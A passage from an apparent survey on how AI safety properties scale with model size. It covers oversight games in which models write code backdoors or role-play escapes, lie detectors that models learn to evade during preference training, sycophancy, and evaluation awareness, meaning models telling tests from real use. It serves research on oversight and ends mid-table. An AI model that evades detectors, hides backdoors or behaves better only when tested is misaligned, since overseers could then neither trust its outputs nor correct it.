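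The slope in Backdoor Code is steep because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at getting past the inspector. Once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor, the line should flatten.

### Oversight in several steps

If the gap between an overseer and a model is too wide, the overseer could first check a slightly stronger model, which would then check a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They assume that a model becomes a trusted overseer once it passes its check, and that every check in the chain has to succeed.

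With n equal steps and both slopes equal to 1, the chance of success is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ_d − Δ_g + Δ_g/n)/400))^(−n)

Δ_g is the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model, and Δ_d is the difference between their ratings in the game. If Δ_g is 400 and Δ_d is 0, the final model is much more capable overall, but the game gives overseers a large enough advantage that the two start out evenly matched.

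| Steps | General gap in each step | Chance in each game | Chance of winning every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Adding a step makes each game easier for the overseer but also gives it another game to win. In this example, an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, so it wins only 91% of games even when the steps are tiny. A long enough chain is therefore almost certain to fail somewhere.

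If the game doesn't favour overseers, extra steps lower the success rate. In a game where equally capable models are evenly matched, oversight across a gap of 400 succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 5.8% with two. The success rates for the four games at a gap of 400 already use the best number of steps for each game, and they fall further at wider gaps.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the games are independent, but a model that evades its overseer becomes the next overseer and might let others do the same. In Burns's chess experiments, training a chain of models in stages helped, but those models passed on labels and had no reason to deceive each other.

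### What the ratings rest on

The success rates at a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, whose arena ratings covered only 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest inspectors. The team got an oversight success rate of 10% only by extending the fitted lines past the data and assuming that they do not plateau.

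Arena ratings are also a rough measure of general ability, because people's preferences between chat answers partly reflect style. The team suspects that this explains some of the irregular results among weaker models. If the ratings stretch or compress real differences in ability, they also change the fitted slopes, which may therefore not hold for another measure such as compute.

The games are role-play. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that describes a clever escape may be unable to carry one out. In Wargames, the outcome also depends on the tendencies of the narrator, which is itself a language model. For example, the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Stricter rules, meant to make stronger models escape more often, hardly changed the results. The flat line may therefore reflect this game more than escape in general. There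 are no field data to check it against, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight protocols in production.

### Lie detectors for weak judges

An overseer who can't judge an answer may be able to use the model's internal activity instead. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a simple classifier on activations from a model's middle layer to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. During preference labelling, an expensive judge who prefers the truth reviews the answers that the classifier flags as deceptive, and a cheap judge who tends to fall for lies reviews the rest. The resulting preferences train the reward model.

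Models trained this way still have an incentive to lie, because a lie that escapes the detector earns the highest reward. With reinforcement learning, more than 85% of their answers could be deceptive. The models became honest when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept them near their starting point. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method on five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They held the KL divergence from the starting model at about 0.15 for every size, instead of holding the KL penalty constant. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

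If this drop followed a power law in model size, the exponent would be about −0.15, and each tenfold increase in size would cut undetected deception by 29%. The team didn't fit a power law and tested only whether the rate tends to fall with size. It did so reliably when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. At lower detection rates, the evidence for Llama depended on a single run of the 405-billion-parameter model, and Qwen showed no significant trend at 70% or below.

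The detector catches 99% of the lies written in advance for the dataset, but 14% of the trained model's answers were counted as undetected lies. If the detector also caught 99% of the model's own lies, undetected lies could make up at most 1% of its answers. The model must therefore lie in ways that the detector misses more often, or GPT-4o, which judged the answers and agreed with people 86% of the time, must have mislabeled some truthful answers as lies. Retraining the detector on the trained model's activations made no clear difference.

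Only part of the improvement with size comes from better oversight. Larger models gave the detector cleaner signals, but their reward models also learned the cheap judge's preference for undetected lies more accurately, except at the highest detection rates. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, larger models' greater honesty before reinforcement learning offset this. In most of their experiments, that starting honesty and the reward model's preferences had effects of similar size. Canale's truthfulness results had a similar explanation, since the largest model had little left to correct.

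### When the detector meets unfamiliar data

These results depend on a detector trained on the same kind of data as the task. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and have to use a detector trained on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on MASK, in which prompts pressure a model to lie, and on TrueFalseFacts, a small set of simple true and false statements. They set each detector to catch 90% of lies on the task and counted how many honest answers it flagged.

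| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The borrowed detectors kept undetected deception close to its level with the original detector, especially at high detection rates and in larger models. The main problem was the extra work for the expensive judge, which would have to review at least 430 out of 1,000 honest answers from the Qwen model instead of 19. This defeats the purpose of the detector, which is to reduce the number of expensive judgements.

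A mismatch can also arise within one task. The team trained the detector on text from other models but fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on its own answers. At high detection rates, the detector flagged more than half of the model's honest answers. Adding the model's own answers to the detector's training data kept false alarms much lower.

One version of the method drops the expensive judge and rejects every flagged answer. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, 10% to 20% of answers were still undetected lies, about the same as with the full method. This version also worked in one test where the detector flagged roughly half of the honest answers. The team still advises using it only when false alarms are rare, because each one trains the model against an honest answer.

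Models would probably fool a real judge more often as the capability gap grows and they become more persuasive. The experiment leaves this out because its judge was a fixed rule that chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time, whatever the size of the model. Anyone who read the conversation carefully could also see the lies. Reasoning at length might make deception harder to detect, but none of the models did so before answering. The favourable trend therefore applies to a detector that improves along with the model while the judge's weakness stays the same.

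## Comparisons of released models

Most of the experiments discussed so far required researchers to train or fine-tune the models they studied. Giving one test to many released models and plotting the scores against size takes much less work. Such comparisons can include models far larger than most researchers could train, and they measure the finished product, after the developer's safety training. Their weakness is that released models differ in data, training recipe and date as well as size.

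| Model (invented numbers) | Parameters | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 family, small | 1 billion | 40 |
| 2023 family, large | 10 billion | 36 |
| 2025 family, small | 10 billion | 60 |
| 2025 family, large | 100 billion | 56 |

A straight line fitted to the scores of all four models rises by 8 points for each tenfold increase in size, but within each family the larger model scores 4 points lower. This company improved its safety training between 2023 and 2025 and also started building larger models, so the line's upward slope is due to the better training, not to size.

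Comparing models within one family avoids most of this problem. But many families have only two or three sizes, and even these may have been trained differently. For example, developers often train the smaller models on the outputs of a larger one.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In one, the model must finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, probably because they had memorised the saying better.

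Most of the downward trends found in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, did not continue at larger scale. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) ran eleven of the contest's tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and up to about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Scores kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. A law fitted to the contest's models would have predicted the wrong direction for more than half of the tasks.

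*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found inverse scaling in sycophancy, a behaviour that matters more for alignment. Among models with up to 52 billion parameters, larger ones more often repeated a user's stated opinion back to them, and RLHF didn't remove this tendency. Canale found the same rise in Qwen2.5 base models. Results from two unrelated model families are better evidence than results from one, but neither result is a fitted scaling law.

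### Safety scores that track ability

A safety score can also rise with size for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on general ability tests into a single score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it. Benchmarks of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics correlated closely, while tests of social bias and resistance to attacks correlated much less. On a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. Higher scores for larger models on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, may therefore only mean that those models know more.

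The clearest power law in any of the recent comparisons may partly have this explanation. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 270 million to about a trillion parameters. In each dilemma, a self-driving car had to hit one of two groups. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, number of people and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much weight each model gave to each factor, and measured the distance D between these nine weights and the average weights of people who had answered similar questions online. With S as the number of parameters,

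D ∝ S^−0.10

A model with ten times as many parameters is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many. The exponent was 0.12 after Takemoto controlled for model family, release date and whether the model reasoned at length before answering. Release date added nothing to the fit, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so training methods had little time to change.

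Size explained only half of the variation in the logarithm of D. A formula in which D falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size explained 47% of the variation in D itself. These figures describe different quantities, so the small gap between them can't show which formula is right. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates. Some models appear twice, with reasoning on and off, so there are fewer than 75 independent points.

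A model that answered at random would give every factor a weight of zero, and so would be some distance from the human average. Part of the improvement with size may therefore come from larger models interpreting the scenarios more accurately and answering more consistently, without any change in their underlying preferences. The human average is also a questionable target, because it includes whatever weight people gave to a pedestrian's gender, fitness or social status.

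### Safety tests that disagree

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested how 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, respond to harmful requests. They found no consistent relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models were less safe. Some of these trends rest on very few models. GPT-OSS, for example, comes in only two sizes. Training methods and the ability to reason before answering mattered more than size.

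Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, instead found that scores in three model families, Qwen3.5, Gemma and Llama, rose with size and then levelled off at around 4 billion parameters. They gave 121 models 46 tests and averaged the results into nine scores and one overall score. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then by only about 3 more points up to 27 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in size fell from about 21 points to about 3.5. Deniz and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour.

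The curve is weak evidence that models need a minimum size to learn safe behaviour. If they did, scores should stay low below that size and then jump, as on Lourie's breakthrough tasks. The Qwen3.5 scores instead rose steadily from the smallest model up. The overall score also includes factual accuracy and the security of generated code, which probably depend heavily on general ability, so the levelling off at 4 billion parameters may not be specific to safety.

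Llama-3.2-1B, with only one billion parameters, is also a counterexample. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on about 44,000 prompts designed to make them write hate speech about one of 16 groups. Llama-3.2-1B refused 36% of the English prompts, more than Qwen3-32B (16%) or Gemma-3-27B (24%). The team then trained it with DPO on refusals, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans, and its refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. A model of this size can evidently apply a learned refusal to a group missing from the training examples, although the team didn't check whether it had also started to refuse harmless requests.

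Brito and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models protect all groups equally. In the Qwen3 family, the gaps widened with size:

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused, all groups | 2% | 16% |
| Standard deviation between groups | 0.4 points | 6.2 points |

The 32-billion-parameter model refused 31% of prompts about Black people, but only 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% about people with physical disabilities. The team concludes that the extra capacity of larger models goes mostly toward protecting the groups most discussed in American public debate.

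Some of this widening was unavoidable, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't treat groups very differently. The standard deviation grew about 15-fold, but it only doubled relative to the average refusal rate, from about 0.2 to 0.4. The larger model also protected every group named here better, since the small model's refusal rate must have been close to 2% for each. The remaining difference is still large, though. The Llama model had a standard deviation of 5.9 points with an average refusal rate more than twice Qwen3-32B's, so a high refusal rate doesn't require a much wider spread.

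*The Selective Safety Trap*, a conference abstract that seems to describe the same work, states that the variance between groups grows linearly with model size. It gives 33% as the largest difference between groups within one model, while the full paper gives 42%. Since a one-billion-parameter model had almost the same spread between groups as a model 32 times its size, the linear trend can't hold across model families.

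The disagreement between these studies is less surprising if post-training has a larger effect than size. Deniz and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and size but different fine-tuning. When developers trained one of these models to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, its score for handling deliberately altered inputs fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100.

### A proposed law for evaluation awareness

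All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way during a test as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, could inflate safety scores. If a scaling law predicted evaluation awareness from model size, developers could judge how far to trust tests of their next model.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) proposed a scaling law for evaluation awareness in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They ran 203 pairs of example prompts through each model, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and recorded the activations at every layer. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation for real use from the average for tests to get a direction, known as a probe. They then scored 400 new prompts by how far their activations pointed along that direction.

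They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against model size.

The team reports a clear power law over 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, but gives no exponent or measure of fit. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so it can't follow a rising power law forever. The team names only ten models outside the Qwen family and excludes the Qwen2.5 models from the main analysis, so the law is probably based on ten data points.

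Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous, and cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. In an appendix, they show that Qwen's scores didn't rise with model size. Leaving out a family that contradicts a law makes the law look more general than it is, unless there is independent evidence that the family's data are bad. They also treated anomalies inconsistently, since they kept Gemma-3-27B even though its best layer was layer 3, which they describe as an anomaly similar to Qwen2.5-32B's best layer being layer 2.

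Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, checked the reason for the exclusion. The earlier reports about Qwen concerned mathematics tests, not the benchmark used here. Manek gave each model the first 60% of a benchmark question and compared its continuation with the real one. The overlap was equally low in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The benchmark questions were also harder for every model to predict than a set of comparison questions, whereas memorisation would be expected to make them easier. Simple memorisation therefore doesn't explain Qwen's scores, although the models may still have learned about AI testing more generally from other texts.

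Manek then applied nearly the same probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Later the same month, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reported probe results for about three dozen models. The table lists the AUROC of the best layer at each size. The results from Nayan's team are for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Manek | Nayan and colleagues |
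|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | – |
| Gemma 2: 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.69, 0.71, – |
| Gemma 3: 1, 4, 12 | – | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2: 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.70 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The difference between the two largest Qwen2.5 models could easily be noise, but the drop at 7 billion parameters and the decline in Gemma 2 are too large to be noise. The scores follow no general power law, and a model with one billion parameters has the highest score in the table.

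The original finding by Chaudhary and colleagues may still hold for some of the models they tested. They tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, whereas Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Qwen2.5 was the only family in both studies, and both found that its scores don't rise steadily with size. Nayan found that scores rose with size in three instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models but not in their base versions, which scored 0.76, 0.77 and 0.70.

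The measurement isn't very stable either. The two 2026 papers' results match almost exactly for Llama 3.2, but from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the score falls by 0.10 in one paper and rises slightly in the other. Choosing the best layer probably adds to the instability. In the instruction-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the best layer scores 0.81, but the average layer scores 0.51, the same as guessing. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which by itself tends to raise the maximum. Prompt format also affects the score. Chaudhary and colleagues got much lower scores from one GPT-OSS model when they changed the template around the prompt.

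A probe shows only that a model's activations contain the information, so Nayan and colleagues also tested models by prompting. They asked 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters whether each of 500 conversations came from a test. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, so its effect could be as large as that of a hundredfold increase in parameters. Reasoning before answering made no reliable difference.

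Much of this apparent awareness came from recognising the format of test questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.62 on prompts in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and tests could look like casual chat. One Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51.

The team compared six measures of evaluation awareness and its effects across the models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests were less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed. But the ability to spot tests was unrelated to the strength of the probe signal (correlation −0.11), so even a reliable power law for probe signal strength would not predict how well a larger model recognises a test when asked.

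It also wouldn't predict how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real. The first drop fits the worry that models behave better under test, but that worry wouldn't explain the second.

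### Consistent and scattered errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One gives the same wrong answer every time, and the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking a model the same question at least 30 times:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The team defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if none is. The team sees consistent errors as what one would expect from a model pursuing the wrong goal, and scattered errors as more like industrial accidents.

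One study tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and ranked the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Incoherence fell as models grew on easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

Total error fell with size throughout, and incoherence can rise at the same time if bias shrinks faster than variance. Suppose bias² and variance both start at 0.5, and that bias² falls as N^−0.5 and variance as N^−0.3:

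| Model size (invented exponents) | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 72% |

The largest model here is the most incoherent, but its answers also scatter the least. "More incoherent" describes only what kind of error remains.

Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern more clearly in small transformers they trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path. In the released models, the length of reasoning predicted incoherence better than size did. Qwen3 models of all sizes were nearly equally incoherent on questions that took the same length of reasoning.

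The team concludes that advanced models are more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion goes well beyond the tests, most of which had known right answers and gave the models little reason to pursue anything else. The team expects consistent errors to dominate when the training objective is wrong, because more capable models will follow it more closely. Gao's reward models are one such objective. Averaging several answers also divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. The remaining consistent errors may therefore deserve more attention than their shrinking share suggests.

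### One model per generation

People most want predictions for the largest models, but their developers often release only one or two per generation and don't publish their sizes. Deniz and colleagues compared consecutive generations of seven model families on overall score and on privacy, which covers whether a model leaks memorised personal data and whether it recognises sensitive requests.

| Older and newer model | Change in overall score | Change in privacy score |
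|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | +3.8 | −21.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Llama4-17B-16E | +1.2 | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B | +3.3 | −6.8 |
| Gemma2-27B, Gemma3-27B | −2.8 | −4.1 |
| Claude-3.5, Claude-4.5 | +4.9 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | +2.6 | +1.0 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, as are the two Gemma models, yet privacy fell in both pairs. Something else in the training must have caused those declines, and it could have caused the others too, so these comparisons don't establish that privacy gets worse as models grow.

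More generations wouldn't solve this. Suppose the score of generation i is

score_i = a + b × log N_i + r_i

where N_i is the model's size, b is the effect of size and r_i is the effect of everything else that changed in that generation. With one model per generation, each score brings its own unknown r_i, so any value of b fits the data perfectly. A developer could estimate b by training several sizes with the same recipe, because r_i is then the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison. Outsiders who see only the flagship model can't do this, even if they know its size.

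Release decisions can also distort the series. If a company holds back a model that fails its safety tests, the data omit the least safe model, and the trend across released models looks better than the trend across all the models the company trained.

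## Theoretical reasons to expect smooth laws, or breaks in them

We can't tell from a few released models whether a trend will continue. Theory might help if it explained why loss follows a power law and whether the same reasons apply to task scores or safety. Several existing explanations of the loss law make it unsurprising that average loss falls smoothly, but they give much less reason to expect a smooth curve for a single ability.

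### Fitting a function piece by piece

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat a neural network as a function approximator. Suppose the data vary in d independent directions. The model divides this d-dimensional space into small cubes of side s and fits a simple function inside each. Filling the space takes about s^−d cubes. If the number of cubes grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, s shrinks as N^(−1/d).

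With a linear function in each cube, the error at a typical point is proportional to s². The loss above its floor E grows with the square of that error, so

L − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

If d is 8, halving s requires 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16, so the exponent is 0.5. With a larger d, the exponent is smaller, and the law holds over a wider range of model sizes because each halving of s requires a greater increase in parameters.

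The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions the network keeps because they matter for the task. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors. When they trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the measured d was close to 4 divided by the exponent. The relation also held well for small image classifiers trained on one standard dataset.

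Language models didn't match the theory's prediction. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but the measured value in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was at least 90. The theory gives only a minimum exponent, because data with special structure can be easier to fit, so this mismatch doesn't refute it. A d of 90 implies an exponent of at least 0.044, which Kaplan's satisfies. But the theory concerns the loss above its floor, and Kaplan's formula has no floor. Hoffmann's formula does, so its exponent of 0.34 is arguably the fairer comparison. That exponent implies a d of only about 12. It is consistent with the theory's minimum but far above it.

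Sharma and Kaplan also describe how such a law could break. The data might occupy a pancake-shaped space, wide in most directions but thin in one. Small models don't need to divide the thin direction. Once the cubes in larger models are smaller than the pancake's thickness, those models have to divide that direction too, so d rises and the loss starts to fall more slowly.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

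In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills ("quanta"), such as knowing a fact or continuing a numbered list. They also assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the k-th skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), the skills beyond the first n matter for a share proportional to n^−α. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's parameter count N, so the excess loss falls as N^−α.

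In an invented example, skill k is needed for 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens, or half of them for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Each skill takes a million parameters, and lacking it adds 1 nat to the loss on the tokens that need it. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the missing ones affect 1/(n+1) of tokens.

| Parameters | Average excess loss (nats) | Excess loss where skill 30 matters | Excess loss where skill 100 matters |
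|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 million | 0.048 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 million | 0.024 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 million | 0.012 | 0 | 1 |
| 160 million | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The average excess loss roughly halves each time the model doubles in size, even though each skill appears all at once. When the model learns skill 100, the average drops by just 1%, from 1/100 to 1/101 of a nat.

Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 small puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, at different network sizes, but the average loss followed a power law.

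The evidence from real text is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, after the team excluded the largest model because it was off the trend. From that exponent, the theory predicts a slope of −1.083 for skill frequency against rank. The team grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's parameters in training, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That fits the prediction, but it fits any loss exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44 equally well, including Kaplan's and Hoffmann's.

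A sharper test compares the exponents for data and parameters. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. Kaplan found the reverse, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, and so did Besiroglu's corrected fit of Hoffmann's results, with 0.37 and 0.35. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training time, for which the skills model usually predicts too small an exponent. It proposes a "domino" model instead, in which skills are learned one after another and the exponents for size and training time are equal.

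### Less averaging in a single task

Total loss averages over all the skills that text requires, but a test may need only a few. Under Michaud's account, scores rise gradually on a task whose skills are spread widely through the learning order, and jump on a task that needs one skill, or several that models learn at about the same size. If a dangerous ability depended on skill 100 in the example, tests on models with up to 80 million parameters would show no progress, even though their average loss fell steadily.

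*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split language models' loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. But such jumps don't seem to be typical. When Michaud's team looked at individual tokens, the loss on most of them improved at several model sizes rather than just one. The team suggests this is because most tokens draw on several skills, but concedes that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the apparent jumps could also be noise, since there was only one training run per size.

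The skills account can't explain every irregular task either. Its simple form implies that learning more skills never makes a model worse at anything, but Lourie and colleagues found tasks on which scores fell as loss improved.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast the model size at which an ability appears by estimating how often that ability helps to predict text. The estimate would have to be accurate, because with the Pythia exponent, a tenfold error in the frequency changes the predicted model size about eightfold. The method is also of little use for forecasting alignment, because the order of learning depends on how much each skill lowers the pretraining loss, and safety training optimises a different objective.

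### Rival sources of the exponent

Loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. No frequencies or correlations in these data follow a power law, but the loss did, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss much better than an exponential curve. Scaling laws therefore don't require skills with power-law frequencies, though such skills may be enough to produce one.

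For real text, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β. A training set of P tokens has sampling noise proportional to P^(−1/2), so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance n* that grows as P^(1/(2β)). The second property is how much distant context helps. With n earlier tokens to go on, the best possible loss exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^−γ. Substituting n* for n gives

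L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

With invented values of 0.3 for γ and 0.75 for β, the exponent is 0.2. Ten times the data would let the model use context from 4.6 times as far back and cut the excess loss by 37%.

The predictions closely matched the measured curves for two kinds of transformer on two datasets, short children's-style stories and Wikipedia articles. This is the best quantitative test of any of these theories on language. The test isn't fully independent of training, because the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. The theory covers only loss limited by data, and it assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within reach.

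*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, that the exponents are the same for all data and only the coefficients change. It predicts an exponent of one third for model size and one sixth for compute. Hoffmann's model-size exponent of 0.34 fits this well, but Barkeshli's results conflict with it because the model-size exponent changed steadily as his team replaced real text with simpler and simpler imitations.

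At least three theories can account for some measured exponents in language, but they differ on what would change those exponents. A developer can't yet use any of these theories to predict how a new dataset will change the exponent for model size.

### Breaks beyond the data

Some measured curves bend, and others fall, rise and fall again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe both kinds as power laws joined end to end. With one break, their formula is

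y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is the measured property and x is the scale, such as model size or the amount of data. The constant a is the limit, b sets the height, d₁ is the value of x where the break occurs (not a dimension), and f₁ sets how gradual the break is. Once a is subtracted, the curve on logarithmic axes has slope −c₀ when x is far below d₁, because the last factor is close to 1. When x is far above d₁, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁).

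Suppose c₁ is 1, so that the curve becomes much steeper after the break. The table shows how far it then lies below the original straight line:

| Scale relative to the break | Sharp break (f₁ = 0.2) | Gradual break (f₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.0002% | 9% |
| One half | 0.6% | 33% |
| At the break | 13% | 50% |
| Ten times | 90% | 91% |

A gradual break gives some warning. If the break is sharp, a developer whose largest model is a tenth of the way to it would have to measure y to within a few parts in a million to detect it, and ordinary variation between training runs is far larger than that.

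Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points up to about 415 examples.

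Their formula has otherwise extrapolated well. It was the most accurate on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks in a collection of published curves, while no other formula was best on more than 14% of either. But most of those fits included data from around a break. With enough breaks, the formula can also match any smooth curve, so a close fit is little evidence that it is the true form. Each additional break adds three constants to fit, which is a lot for a safety study with five model sizes.

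*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods predict a single curve, and proposes a Bayesian method instead. A range of curves conveys uncertainty better than a single curve, but its width far from the data depends largely on how common the forecaster assumed breaks to be.

### Adding power laws together

A curve can also bend without any break in its parts. The total alignment burden, which Canale models as a sum of one power law per risk, is an example:

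B(N) = Σ a_r × N^(α_r)

The local slope is the exponent that the total appears to have near one model size. Differentiating B with respect to log N multiplies each term by its own exponent, and dividing by B then gives

local slope = Σ w_r × α_r

where w_r is risk r's share of the total burden. The local slope is therefore an average of the exponents, weighted by these shares. As N grows, terms with larger exponents take a larger share, so the average moves towards them. Canale shows that the slope rises, per unit of log N, by exactly the weighted variance of the exponents. It stays constant only if they are all equal.

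Take B = 100N^0.5 + N^1.2, with N in arbitrary units:

| N | First term | Second term | Second term's share | Local slope |
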